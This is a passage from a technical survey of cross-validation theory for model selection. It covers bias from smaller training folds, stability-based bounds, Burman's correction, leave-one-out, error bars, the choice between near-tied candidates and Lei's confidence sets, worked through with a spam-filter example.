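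A bias that is the same for every candidate λ does not affect which one is chosen, since it raises all the scores equally. Bias can change the choice when the candidates' risks fall at different rates as n grows. Suppose a simple filter has expected risk 0.100 + 5/n and a flexible one 0.095 + 48/n. Trained on 10,000 emails, the flexible filter is better, at 0.0998 against 0.1005. Five-fold cross-validation compares them at 8,000 emails, where the simple filter is better, at 0.1006 against 0.1010, so five-fold would favour the wrong filter even with no noise in the scores. Ten-fold cross-validation compares them at 9,000 and gets the order right. The wrong choice raises the risk by only 0.0007 here, as expected when the candidates are close enough for a small change in n to reverse their order.

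Aghbalou and colleagues cite a 2008 example by Arlot in which the risk of the model selected by K-fold cross-validation exceeds the best available risk by a fixed factor at every sample size.

### Stable algorithms that K-fold cross-validation misjudges

Aghbalou and colleagues constructed two problems to show that the large bias term can be close to the true bias, even though adding up stability constants is a crude way to bound it.

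The first is regression on a single input with a squared penalty. The input X is 1/M or −1/M with equal probability, for some number M > 1, and the target Y is M or −M with the same sign. The product XY is then always 1 and X² is always 1/M², so every training set of a given size produces the same coefficient. They set the penalty to 1/ln n − 1/M², which makes that coefficient exactly ln n. The loss on every example is

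(M − (ln n)/M)²

which falls slowly as n grows. Removing one example changes it by about 2/n at most, so the algorithm is stable with C = 2. Nothing in the problem is random once the sizes are given, so the deviation is zero and the whole error is bias. It is at least

2 × ln(K/(K − 1)) × (1 − 1/M)

which nearly equals the upper bound when M is large. With M = 10, N = 10,000 and K = 5, the cross-validation score is 82.83 and the final model's risk is 82.43.

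The gap of 0.41 is half a percent of the loss. Aghbalou and colleagues state that the loss in this problem is at most M, but the formula shows that it can approach M². The example needs a loss this large because the risk has to keep falling in proportion to ln n without going below zero, so the range of the loss must grow with the sample size. This is why the theorem requires N ≤ e^M, which means M must be at least 9.2 for N = 10,000 and at least 13.8 for N = 1,000,000.

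Their second problem uses stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights one example at a time. The inputs point one way along a line with probability 2/3 and the opposite way with probability 1/3, and the loss is linear along that line. The step sizes add up to ln n, so with more data the weights move further and the risk keeps falling. Aghbalou and colleagues give a lower bound of ln(K/(K − 1))/3 on the expected error, but this is the change in loss on one particular input. Averaging over both kinds of input, as the definition of risk requires, reduces it to ln(K/(K − 1))/9, or 0.025 for five folds. The error still does not shrink with N, under the same condition N ≤ e^M.

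For every N there is a stable algorithm and a distribution on which K-fold cross-validation errs by a fixed amount, but the example changes with N. The theorems therefore show that no function h(N) that goes to zero can bound the expected error for all distributions and all algorithms with β_n ≤ C/n. They do not exhibit one algorithm that cross-validation misjudges at every sample size. Aghbalou and colleagues add that if the limits on the loss and on the stability may both grow like ln N, a single distribution keeps the error away from zero at every N.

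This leaves a loophole for losses with a fixed range, since a bound proportional to L² and shrinking slowly with N would survive both examples. An artificial procedure closes it. Suppose that all mail is legitimate and that a filter's loss is the spam probability it assigns. The procedure ignores the emails and, after training on n of them, gives every message the probability

½ + ½ × sin(4 × ln n)

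The loss stays between 0 and 1, and removing one of n training emails changes it by at most 2/(n − 1). With N = 13,850 emails and five folds, the filters trained during cross-validation have a loss of 0.28, while the filter retrained on all the emails has a loss of 0.72. The gap of 0.43 is close to the stability bound of 0.446, and a gap of that size recurs each time N grows by a factor of about 2.2.

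A sensible training algorithm does not keep alternating between improving and getting worse as data accumulate. If an algorithm's expected risk converges to a limit as n grows, the expected bias vanishes for any fixed K, because n and N both go to infinity and the expected risks at the two sizes approach the same limit. Uniform stability alone does not guarantee that such a limit exists, and even when one does, stability gives no rate for the bias. To get a numerical bound on the bias, a developer has to assume something about the learning curve or change the estimate.

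A cross-validation score can be accurate even when the training algorithm is unstable. *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* gives a classification example in which removing a fold changes the risk by 0.25 on average, yet the cross-validation score always equals the final model's risk.

### Correcting the estimate

Burman proposed a correction in 1989, for linear regression:

corrected score = score + (final model's average loss on all N examples) − (fold models' average loss on all N examples)

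The two added terms estimate how much retraining lowers the loss. They require no training beyond the K fold models and the final one, only more predictions. Since each fold model trained on n of the N examples, the formula can be rearranged as

corrected score = final training error + ((K − 1)/K) × (fold validation score − fold training error)

where the fold quantities are averages over the K models. In this form the method starts from the final model's training error, which is too low, and uses the folds to estimate by how much. Suppose the five fold filters have an average loss of 0.060 on their training emails and 0.100 on their validation emails, and the final filter has a training loss of 0.063. The corrected score is 0.063 + 0.8 × 0.040 = 0.095, compared with 0.100 for the ordinary score.

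The factor (K − 1)/K is correct if training error is too low by a/n on average, for some constant a. The final model's training error is then too low by a/N on average. The average gap in the folds is a/n, and multiplying it by (K − 1)/K = n/N gives a/N, so the correction removes the bias exactly.

For uniformly stable algorithms with β_n ≤ C/n, Aghbalou and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 6δ

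|corrected score − R(final model)| ≤ 6C/N + 3(4C + 2L) × sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

The bound no longer contains the term that did not shrink. In the worked example, with C = 2, L = 1, N = 10,000 and a total failure probability of 0.1, the bound is 0.43, so the corrected estimate has no useful guarantee at this size either. The table shows how the bounds change with more data.

| Estimate | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
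|---|---|---|
| Five folds | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Ten folds | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Twenty folds | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| Corrected, any number of folds | 0.43 | 0.043 |

At 10,000 examples, the ordinary ten-fold score has a smaller bound than the corrected one. The factor of 3 in the corrected score's bound comes from the proof, which applies McDiarmid's inequality separately to the final training error, the fold training errors and the fold validation scores. Applying it once to their sum would lower that bound from 0.43 to about 0.32.

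The correction relies on training error being informative. Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimate for stable predictors*, points out that the rule which copies the label of the nearest training example has zero training error whatever its risk. Its corrected score is therefore (K − 1)/K times the ordinary one. If the labels were coin tosses, five-fold cross-validation would correctly estimate the error at about 0.5, and the correction would lower this to about 0.4. The theorem does not cover this rule, because the rule is not uniformly stable. The same arithmetic applies to any model that fits its training data perfectly, as large neural networks often do.

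### Choosing among candidates with the corrected score

With T candidates, a union bound over the list gives a guarantee for selection. If β_n ≤ C/n holds for every candidate with the same C, Aghbalou and colleagues prove that the candidate with the lowest corrected score has, with probability at least 1 − 6δ,

excess risk ≤ 12C/N + 6(4C + 2L) × sqrt(ln(T/δ) / N)

Here the excess risk compares candidates after retraining on all N examples, which is the comparison the developer cares about. The bound goes to zero as N grows and depends on T only logarithmically, but its constants are large. For 20 candidates in the worked example, the bound is 1.6, more than the largest possible loss, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2.6 million examples. A single split into 8,000 training and 2,000 validation emails guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.077 with the same probability and without assuming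 stability. That guarantee covers only filters trained on 8,000 emails, so it holds only if the developer deploys the selected filter without retraining.

Requiring a common C also restricts the list. For filters with a squared penalty, C grows as λ falls, so the smallest λ on the list determines C for all of them.

An appendix to the same work covers training algorithms with internal randomness, such as stochastic gradient descent. It gives a valid bound of order C/N on the average error of the corrected score for one algorithm. Its bound on the average excess risk from selection, also of order C/N and independent of T, cannot be right. Two classifiers fixed before anyone sees the data have C = 0, so the bound would imply that cross-validation always picks the better one, but noise in the scores sometimes reverses their order. The proof fails because it bounds the average error for each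 candidate separately and then applies that bound to the winner, which depends on the data.

Aghbalou and colleagues tested model selection with support vector machines, which fit a regularised boundary or curve to the data, on eight public datasets of 351 to 1,055 examples. Four were regression tasks scored by squared error, and four were classification tasks scored by the hinge loss, a substitute for the error rate. They set aside a third of each dataset for testing and used the rest to choose among 1,000 penalty values from 0.1 to 100 by three-, four- or five-fold cross-validation. The table gives some of the test losses, with estimated standard deviations in brackets.

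| Task and number of folds | Ordinary score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength, 3 | 146.9 (13.8) | 126.5 (10.2) |
| Concrete strength, 5 | 137.1 (11.5) | 123.6 (9.3) |
| Fish toxicity, 3 | 1.183 (0.16) | 1.035 (0.14) |
| Raisin varieties, 3 | 0.470 (0.048) | 0.419 (0.038) |
| Raisin varieties, 5 | 0.420 (0.039) | 0.419 (0.038) |
| Audit risk, 5 | 0.107 (0.025) | 0.106 (0.024) |

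The corrected score led to a lower test loss than the ordinary method in all 24 comparisons. Only four of the differences exceed one standard deviation of the ordinary method's loss, three of them on the concrete data. The comparisons for the three fold counts also reuse the same examples, so the 24 results are far from independent. But both selected models are tested on the same examples, so the difference between their losses probably varies less than either loss alone, and the consistent direction is some evidence that the correction helps.

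On the fish, housing and biodegradability data, the corrected score gave the same test loss for all three fold counts, probably because it selected the same penalty each time, while the ordinary score's test loss varied with the fold count. This fits the theory, in which the ordinary score's bias depends on the number of folds K and the corrected score has almost no bias. The gains from the correction were usually largest with three folds, where the ordinary score's bias is largest. These results don't test the bound itself, which exceeds 1 for samples this small if C = 2.

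### Measuring stability instead of assuming it

The bounds so far need a constant C that holds for every possible dataset, and such a constant may be much larger than the change in loss on the data at hand. Cory-Wright and Gómez (2025), in *Stability Regularized Cross-Validation*, replace C with μ, the candidate's instability measured on the data. For each fold, they average the absolute difference in loss between the final model and the model trained without that fold over all N examples. The largest of the K averages is μ.

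The final model's risk can exceed the risk of a fold model by no more than the average change in loss on new data. The measurement understates that change if the models behave more alike on the examples they trained on than on new ones. Cory-Wright and Gómez allow for this with a tolerance c. They replace μ by q(μ, c), the largest average change on new data that the kl inequality from the section on fixed lists permits when the observed average is μ. For a loss between 0 and 1, their theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all T candidates at once,

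R(final model) ≤ score + q(μ, c) + sqrt(K × ln(2KT/δ) / (2N))

The last term bounds the deviation by applying Hoeffding's inequality to each fold. For 20 candidates, five folds, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.044. If μ = 0.01 and c = 0.01, then q is 0.031, and the risk exceeds the score by at most 0.075.

The weak point is c, which the developer can't determine from the data. It has to cover every change in loss the training algorithm could produce on any dataset. If there were S possible changes, c would be about ln(S)/N. With N = 10,000, c = 0.01 therefore allows for roughly e^100 of them, and a flexible model can produce far more. For such models, the stability assumption becomes an assumption about the size of the set of possible models, the kind of assumption stability theory was meant to avoid.

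The measured instability μ can still help with selection, because c is the same for every candidate. Cory-Wright and Gómez minimise the score plus a weight times μ. They choose the weight, which may be zero, by an outer round of cross-validation. On 13 regression datasets, this lowered the average test error by 5.6% for regression restricted to a few inputs and by 6.8% for decision trees. For a simplified form of ridge regression, they prove that the rule lowers the expected test error when the signal is weak relative to the noise and raises it when the signal is strong.

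### Leave-one-out cross-validation

With K = N, each fold model lacks a single example and the bias is at most β_N. In the worked example that is 0.0002, compared with 0.446 for five folds. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove an exact form of this for the average:

E[R(final model) − leave-one-out score] = E[loss(A(S), z) − loss(A(S without i), z)]

where z is a new example. On average, then, the score is off only by the effect of one more training example.

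They also bound the average squared error. For a loss between 0 and L,

E[(R(final model) − leave-one-out score)²] ≤ L²/(2N) + 3Lβ

and here β only has to limit the average change in loss when one example is removed, over random datasets and new examples. This weaker condition is hypothesis stability. With L = 1 and β = 2/N, the right-hand side is 0.00065 at N = 10,000, a typical error of about 0.025. Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a limit of 0.081 that holds with probability 0.9, which is better than the 0.12 from McDiarmid's inequality. At a failure probability of 0.01 the order reverses, with 0.25 from Chebyshev's inequality and 0.16 from McDiarmid's.

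Lei applies McDiarmid's inequality to the leave-one-out score alone and obtains a bound of 0.061 for the same example at a failure probability of 0.1. However, this bounds how far the score is from the training algorithm's average risk, not from the risk of the one filter the developer has trained.

Cornec treats all forms of cross-validation together and shows how the best choice depends on stability. Let p be the fraction of data in each validation set, so p = 1/K for K folds, and let s be a stability factor, larger for less stable algorithms. Under a weak stability condition the bias is at most 2sp and the deviation is of order 1/√(Np), so a larger validation set reduces one and increases the other. The two balance when p is proportional to

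(1/(s²N))^(1/3)

and the expected error is then of order (s/N)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, with N = 10,000 this suggests holding out about 5% of the data if s = 1 and 1% if s = 10. A less stable algorithm calls for smaller validation sets, because it loses more when examples are missing from training.

The deviation of order 1/√(Np) is what a single validation set would give. Under a stronger stability condition, Cornec proves that the errors of the many folds average out, so the validation sets need not grow with N. The expected error is then of order s/√N, and leave-one-out is preferred once N is large enough. The constants are again too large for the bound to be useful numerically. For s = 1 (which corresponds to C = 2), N = 10,000 and a failure probability of 0.1, the main term of the bound is about 0.98.

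Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, reach a similar conclusion for unstable training. They measure bias as the mean squared difference between the average risk of the fold models and the risk of the final model. For one linear learning rule, this bias dominates the error, and using as many folds as possible is best. In other cases, the dependence between folds dominates, and fewer folds are better.

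Leave-one-out also takes N training runs per candidate, so comparing 20 values of λ on 10,000 emails would take 200,000 runs, while five folds would take 100. For least squares with a squared penalty, a shortcut computes all N leave-one-out losses from one fit. For most other models, the developer has to accept some bias, correct for it, or deploy a model trained on part of the data.

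## Number of folds, error bars and near-tied candidates

Increasing the number of folds, K, leaves more data for training each fold model, which shrinks the bias described in the last section. K also affects how noisy the cross-validation score is. That noise determines how wide the score's error bar should be and how often a worse candidate is chosen over a better one.

### What averaging over folds gains

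With five folds on the 500 emails, each fold score averages 100 losses. If the filters trained with a given λ mislabel 10% of mail, each fold score has a standard deviation of 0.030. If the five fold scores were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.0134, the same as if the developer had tested one such filter on 500 new emails.

They are not independent. Any two of the five filters share 300 of their 400 training emails, and the emails that score one filter help to train the other four. Write Var for the variance of one fold score and Cov for the covariance between two of them, which is positive if they tend to be too high, or too low, on the same datasets. The variance of the cross-validation score is then

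Var/K + ((K − 1)/K) × Cov

The first term hardly changes with K, because using more folds makes each one smaller. Any loss from the overlap is in the second term.

The covariance can cancel the whole gain. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, and the training rule counts the spam in its training set, then calls every new email spam if the count is odd and legitimate if it is even. The risk is always 0.5. If the full dataset has an even number of spam emails, leaving out a spam email makes the count odd and leaving out a legitimate one keeps it even, so the rule labels every left-out email correctly and the leave-one-out score is 0. If the full count is odd, the rule gets every email wrong and the score is 1. The score therefore varies as much as the result of testing on a single email, however large the dataset is.

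People call the early theorems sanity-check bounds because they only compare cross-validation with some simpler estimate. According to Nachum and colleagues, Kearns and Ron proved in 1997 that leave-one-out cross-validation is essentially never worse than the training error. The result covers rules that minimise training error over a class of finite VC dimension, and it requires the risk to change little when one example is removed from the training set. Anthony and Holden extended it to K folds a year later. The guarantee is weak because the training error of a flexible model can be a very poor estimate.

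In 1999, Blum, Kalai and Langford proved that cross-validation does better than a single held-out fold for every K strictly between 2 and N, but they did not quantify the improvement. Their final predictor is unusual because it averages the K fold models without retraining.

In 2013, Kumar, Lokshtanov and colleagues bounded how far the variance of the cross-validation score can exceed its ideal value, which is 1/K of the variance of one fold score. The bound depends on loss stability, a measure of how much one training example affects the model's losses. It assumes that the developer deploys one of the fold models, picked at random. Some of the same researchers had sought a similar result in 2011, but Nachum and colleagues found a mistake in the proof of their theorem.

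### Two sources of error

A developer who retrains on all the data wants to know how far the score lies from the retrained model's risk. For that error, Nachum and colleagues derive

mean squared error = squared loss stability + ((K − 1)/K) × Cov + σ²/N + correction

Squared loss stability is the average of the squared bias from the last section. Cov is the covariance between two fold scores, as before. The term σ²/N is the sampling variance of a test on N new examples, where σ² is the variance of a single loss for a given fold model. The correction is zero if the model's risk doesn't depend on the training data, and small if the risk varies little with the training data.

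The best K depends on whether the stability term or the covariance dominates. Nachum and colleagues analyse one artificial learner for each case.

The majority learner ignores the content of an email and gives every email the label that was more common in training. Suppose again that the labels are coin tosses. The risk is then 0.5 whatever the learner has seen, so the stability term and the correction are both zero. Nachum and colleagues give an exact formula for the covariance, and for large folds it is close to

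K / (2πN × √(2K − 3))

The table uses it to compare the root mean squared error of cross-validation with that of a single fold, for N = 10,000. For a test on 10,000 new emails, this error would be 0.005.

| Folds | Cross-validation | One fold alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0064 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.0070 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 (leave-one-out) | 0.045 | 0.50 |

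Leave-one-out does badly because of datasets in which exactly half the emails are spam. Removing any email from such a dataset leaves the other label in the majority, so the learner mislabels every email and the score is 1. The 0.8% of datasets with this even split account for about 99% of the mean squared error.

The learner is least stable when K is small, because removing a large fold is more likely to change the majority, but this is also when the cross-validation score is most accurate. Bounds based on how often the predictions change wrongly imply that the score is least accurate at small K. The bound of Kumar and colleagues on the variance is of order 1/√N for every K. Ignoring constants, that is 0.01 here, while the true variance for five folds is about 0.00005.

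The majority learner also gives a lower limit on cross-validation's error for a large family of rules. Suppose every email is identical and the labels are coin tosses. Any rule that minimises training error must then predict the more common label, just as the majority learner does. Nachum and colleagues conclude that, for every such rule, the worst-case mean squared error of K-fold cross-validation is at least of order √K/N, whereas a test on N new examples has an error of order 1/N. With five or ten folds, √K is small and the loss is modest, as the table shows, so the result matters mainly for leave-one-out and other schemes with very many folds.

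Other rules do worse, including one that Nachum and colleagues construct. It counts the spam in its training set, divides the count by the square root of the fold size, rounds down, and predicts spam or not depending on whether the result is odd or even. This is a smoothed variant of the odd-or-even rule above. The covariance between two of its fold scores is about 0.042 divided by the fold size, however much training data the folds share. So the mean squared error of the averaged score is of order K/N, as it is for a single fold, and averaging reduces it by a factor of at most about six.

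Each input to the second learner is a list of d whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is a prime, and the label is a fixed weighted sum of them modulo q. The learner picks at random one of the weightings that fit all its training examples. Any wrong weighting gives the right label on only 1/q of inputs, so the risk is either 0 or 1 − 1/q. The learner needs about d examples to identify the true weighting.

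Let d = 90, q = 101 and N = 100. Five-fold cross-validation trains each fold model on 80 examples, which is too few, so the fold models are almost always wrong and the score is about 0.99. The final model trains on all 100 examples, finds the true weighting and has a risk of 0. With ten folds, each fold model trains on 90 examples, which is just enough, and the score's mean squared error is of order 1/q. With leave-one-out, it is of order q^(−10). Here the developer should use as many folds as possible. If N were well below 90, the fold models and the final model would all be wrong, so the score would be accurate for any K.

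More folds help when the risk is still falling steeply near the full sample size, and they hurt when a single training example can switch the learner between two predictions. Few practical learners are as extreme as either of these cases. A regularised spam filter trained on 10,000 emails has neither problem to a serious degree, which is one reason five or ten folds work well enough in practice.

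Kearns and Ron had also claimed that a score cannot be accurate unless the learner's risk is stable. They argued that if removing one example often changes the risk by at least some amount, the score must be off by a corresponding amount on average. Nachum and colleagues found the mistake, which is that the risk may rise on some datasets and fall on others, so the changes can cancel in the average. If removing an example raises the risk by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, the average change is zero, but Kearns and Ron's formula gives at least 0.5. The last section mentioned an unstable learner whose score is always exactly right. Nachum and colleagues do prove a weaker version of the claim. The covariance can never fall below −1/(2N), so it cannot offset a large stability term, and if the model's risk varies little between datasets, an accurate score does require small squared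 loss stability. The mistake doesn't affect the sanity-check bound.

### Error bars from a single run

Many developers compute the error bar by dividing the standard deviation of the K fold scores by √K. This would be right if the fold scores were independent. When they are dependent, the expected value of the squared error bar is (Var − Cov)/K, and the true variance is exactly this plus Cov. For the majority learner with ten folds and N = 10,000, the method gives an error bar of about 0.0046, but the true figure is 0.0077.

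The covariance between fold scores cannot be estimated from their spread, because a shift common to all of them leaves their differences unchanged. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution. Their result does not rule out a method that works for stable algorithms.

Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, supply such a method. They show that for stable algorithms the score behaves like an average of N independent losses. So it approximately follows a normal distribution, and the 95% interval is

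score ± 1.96 × s/√N

where s is the standard deviation of all N individual losses, not of the K fold scores. For a 0-or-1 loss, s² is simply score × (1 − score). If the 500 emails give a five-fold score of 0.08, the interval is 0.08 ± 0.024. A single fold of 100 emails would give ± 0.053.

The condition is that loss stability shrinks faster than s²/N. Loss stability is the average squared change in the model's loss on a new example, minus the model's risk, when one training example is replaced with a fresh one. An algorithm with uniform stability of order 1/N easily meets the condition, because its squared change is of order 1/N². The majority learner fails because one changed label tips the majority with a probability of order 1/√N, and the loss then changes on every email, so its loss stability is of order 1/√N. Subtracting the risk makes the condition weaker, because a change that shifts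 all the losses equally doesn't count. Nearest-neighbour rules can also meet the condition, even though their training error is zero.

Bayle and colleagues tested the intervals with ten folds on a particle-physics classification task and on predicting flight delays. They used 500 training sets at each of several sizes from 700 to 11,000 examples. The algorithms were random forests, neural networks and penalised linear models, all in stable settings. Coverage was close to 95% even at 700 examples, and the intervals were narrower than those of every other method tested. The interval from a single held-out part was also valid but much wider, and a popular method that repeats random splits covered the true value far too rarely.

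For comparison, they computed an interval for regression with a squared penalty, using a concentration inequality of the kind in the last section. The narrowest version was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals. However, their own intervals are asymptotic. The coverage approaches 95% as N grows, but the theorem doesn't bound how far it may be from 95% at N = 500.

### Which risk the interval covers

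Bayle and colleagues' interval covers the average risk of the K models trained during cross-validation. A developer usually wants the risk of the retrained model, and a researcher comparing algorithms may want the average risk of the training procedure over many datasets.

Austern and Zhou proved a similar theorem for the procedure's average risk, and Lei later gave a simpler proof under fewer conditions. The variance is different here because each example contributes noise both by being scored and by changing the models it helps to train. The N losses provide an estimate of only the scoring part. According to Lei, it is unclear how to estimate the total variance consistently without extra examples, but holding back about √N examples (100 out of 10,000) would be enough.

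The training part is often negligible. Suppose we use a sample average to predict new values under squared loss. Replacing one of n examples changes the loss on a new example by order 1/n, but the risk by only order n^(−3/2), because the risk curve is nearly flat near its minimum. Lei shows that when the risk is this much more stable than the loss, the same interval is valid for both the risk of the fold models and the procedure's average risk.

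No such result shows that the interval covers the risk of the one model the developer has retrained. By the theorem of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani in the opening section, the score in least squares can be independent of that model's risk, so an interval around the score covers the risk only if the risk stays close to its average. The risk does stay close when there are few inputs and many examples, and the interval is then a fair guide to all three quantities once the developer allows for the bias from smaller training sets. When there are as many inputs as examples, the retrained model's risk can fall outside the interval.

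### Comparing two candidates

To compare two candidates, the developer applies the same formula to the difference between their losses on each example. If the interval excludes zero, the candidate with the lower average loss is better, with the stated confidence, on average over the fold models.

The stability condition becomes harder to meet because it limits instability relative to the variance of the quantity the developer averages. For one filter with an error rate of 0.2, the variance of the loss is 0.16. For the difference in loss between two filters that disagree on 0.1% of emails, the variance is at most 0.001. The models may be as stable as before, but their instability is now measured against a variance at least 160 times smaller.

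Bayle and colleagues saw this happen with a much less regularised neural network and a random forest with deeper trees. The intervals for each algorithm alone remained accurate, but when they tested whether one algorithm beat the other, the false positive rate rose above the intended 5%. The same happened with every competing test except the one that used a single held-out part.

*The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) gives a sharper example with the Lasso, a linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. The confidence interval from cross-validation covers the risk of a single Lasso fit about as often as it should. Tuning the penalty, however, requires comparing fits with slightly different penalties. For the difference in risk between two such fits, the interval covers the true value far less often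 than it should, and for some comparisons this remains true at any sample size.

### How often the worse candidate wins

When two classifiers with true error rates of 0.200 and 0.205 are compared on m = 1,000 validation examples, the chance that the worse one scores better depends on how much their errors overlap.

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 validation examples to choose between two classifiers with true error rates of 20% and 20.5%. If exactly one classifier is wrong on 4% of examples, the difference between their losses on a single example has a variance of about 0.04. The difference between their validation error rates then has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0063, and the worse classifier wins about 21% of the time, with ties broken at random. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation is 0.018 and the worse classifier wins about 39% of the time. Reducing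 this chance to 5% would take about 4,300 validation examples in the first case and 35,000 in the second.

These mistakes add little to the risk, as with the near-tied filters in the section on fixed lists. The average increase is 0.21 × 0.005, or about 0.001, when the classifiers overlap, and 0.002 when they don't. The mistakes matter more to a scientist who wants to know which variables affect an outcome, or to anyone who will report that one method beats another.

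In this example, more data eventually settle the matter, because the gap of 0.005 is fixed. When the candidates are themselves learning from the data, the gap may shrink as fast as the noise. Lei (2017), in *Cross-Validation with Confidence*, gives a simple case. The outcomes are pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. One candidate always predicts 0, which is the best possible prediction. The other predicts the average of its training examples, so it is always slightly worse. Under squared loss, its score minus the score of the zero rule is

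(training average)² − 2 × (training average) × (validation average)

The difference in validation error between two near-tied candidates combines their true difference in risk, which is of order 1/n for n training points, with noise of order 1/√(nm) for m validation points. With a fixed split such as 80/20, both shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the total sample size, so collecting more data does not make the true difference larger relative to the noise.

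For normally distributed outcomes, the chance of choosing the worse candidate can be calculated exactly. The last row of the table is the limit for large N, and the other rows hold at every sample size.

| Folds | K-fold cross-validation | One fold alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | 18% | 45% |
| Leave-one-out | 16% | 50% |

Averaging over folds helps a good deal here, and more folds help further, unlike with the majority learner. But no K brings the chance close to zero. In 1993, Shao and Zhang separately proved that K-fold and leave-one-out cross-validation can fail in this way when selecting variables for linear regression, and Yang extended the result to more general settings in 2007.

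The failure has little effect on prediction accuracy. With leave-one-out, the developer selects the average only when it lies unusually far from zero, and the average's excess risk in those cases is about 3.6/N. At N = 1,000 that is 0.0036, compared with an unavoidable loss of 1.

Yang's theorem, in the improved form that Lei gives for squared loss, states two conditions under which a fixed number of folds does find the better of two candidates with near certainty. The worse candidate's excess risk over the true function must exceed the better one's by a constant proportion, and m times the worse candidate's excess risk must grow without limit. For models with a fixed number of parameters, the excess risk is of order 1/n, so the second condition requires m/n to grow without limit. In the example above, training on 1% of the data and validating on the other 99% cuts the chance of a wrong choice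 on a single split to about 6%. For more flexible methods, the excess risk may fall only like 1/√n. With 8,000 training and 2,000 validation examples, m/√n is about 22, compared with an m/n of 0.25 in the fixed-parameter case, and an ordinary split is enough.

Training on a small fraction of the data is seldom a good choice, because the fold models are poor and the best λ for 100 emails is usually too strong for 10,000. Lei also describes an online alternative, which tests the current model on each new data point and then trains on it. In the example above, the true differences of 1/n add up to about ln N over a stream of N data points, while the noise grows only like √(ln N). The online method therefore eventually picks the better candidate, but it takes an enormous amount of data to be confident in the choice.

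### Keeping a set of candidates

Another response is to stop insisting on a single winner. Lei's 2017 procedure returns every candidate that the data cannot rule out as the best. On a single split it works as follows:

1. For a given candidate, compute its loss minus each rival's loss on every validation example.
2. For each rival, divide the average difference by its standard error. Take the largest of these ratios, which measures the strongest evidence that some rival is better.
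3. Estimate how large that maximum would be by chance. To do so, subtract the averages from the differences, multiply each validation example's differences by a random draw from a normal distribution, recompute the maximum, and repeat many times.
4. Keep the candidate unless its maximum is among the largest 5% of the simulated ones.

The procedure multiplies all of an example's differences by the same random number. This preserves the correlations between candidates, so it doesn't treat twenty nearly identical filters as twenty separate chances of a fluke. With a large validation set, the procedure keeps the best trained model with probability at least about 95%.

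For the classifiers with error rates of 0.200 and 0.205, m = 1,000 and a disagreement of 4%, the procedure keeps both about 80% of the time, drops the worse one about 20% of the time and drops the better one less than 1% of the time. When the set contains both, a developer learns that 1,000 examples are too few to separate them, which they couldn't tell from the two scores alone.

Lei's 2025 survey extends the idea to K folds and compares two ways of building the set. The simpler one draws an interval around each candidate's score and drops any candidate whose interval lies wholly above another's. It ignores the fact that the scores of similar candidates rise and fall together. In the example, the two scores would have to differ by at least 0.05 for the intervals to separate, whereas a gap of about 0.010 is enough with the paired differences.

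For variable selection in linear regression, Lei proves that choosing the simplest model in the set finds the right variables with probability approaching one as N grows, even with an ordinary number of folds. The result requires a fixed number of variables and a significance level that falls slowly towards zero instead of staying at 5%. Ordinary cross-validation fails here because it chooses a slightly too large model whenever chance gives that model the best score, whereas the simplest-in-set rule requires real evidence before it adds a variable. Many practitioners follow a rougher version, the "one standard error" rule, which takes the simplest model whose score is within one standard error of the best.

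Preferring the simpler model increases the expected risk when that model really is worse. If the classifier with error rate 0.205 were the simpler of the two, the developer would choose it 80% of the time instead of 21%, and the expected excess risk would rise from 0.001 to 0.004. A developer who cares only about predictions is still better off choosing the model with the lowest score.

Like the intervals for comparisons, the K-fold version of the set needs the differences between candidates to be stable relative to their own small variance. Lei notes that this is hardest for two nearly identical settings of the same algorithm. Developers most want a set for these near-ties. The single-split version has no such requirement, because the trained models are fixed before the developer looks at the validation data, but it has only m examples to tell them apart.

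## Checking whether the assumptions hold

The guarantee for a fixed list of candidates scored on one validation set assumes a bounded loss and validation emails drawn independently from the same distribution as the emails the filter will receive. The bounds for retraining after cross-validation and for tuning by gradient descent also need a stability constant for the training method. The developer can look this constant up for some methods, but for most nobody has derived a useful one, and experiments on the training code can't replace the derivation.

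### Is there a known constant?

The opening section quoted the stability bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff for training with a squared penalty. For a support vector machine it becomes

β ≤ κ²/(2λn)

where κ is the length of the longest input vector. For ridge regression with targets between 0 and B,

β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn)

Both have the form C/n, where C grows as regularisation weakens. The table sets κ = B = 1. Its last column gives the sample size at which the main stability term in the high-probability bound, 4C × sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), falls to 0.1 for the support vector machine at δ = 0.05.

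| λ | C, support vector machine | C, ridge regression | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 60,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 200 | 6 million |
| 0.001 | 500 | 2,000 | 600 million |

The stability constant depends on λ, the hyperparameter the developer is tuning, and each value of the constant describes training with λ held fixed. A procedure that picks λ on the same emails may be far less stable, because changing one email can change which λ it picks when two values perform almost equally well.

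Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that their bound is informative only when λ is much larger than 1/√n, and that no theory guarantees that a well-chosen λ stays that large. They guessed that a bound of order 1/√(λn) should be possible. Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 theorem, described in the section on gradient descent, gives a bound of that order, which is informative when λ is much larger than 1/n.

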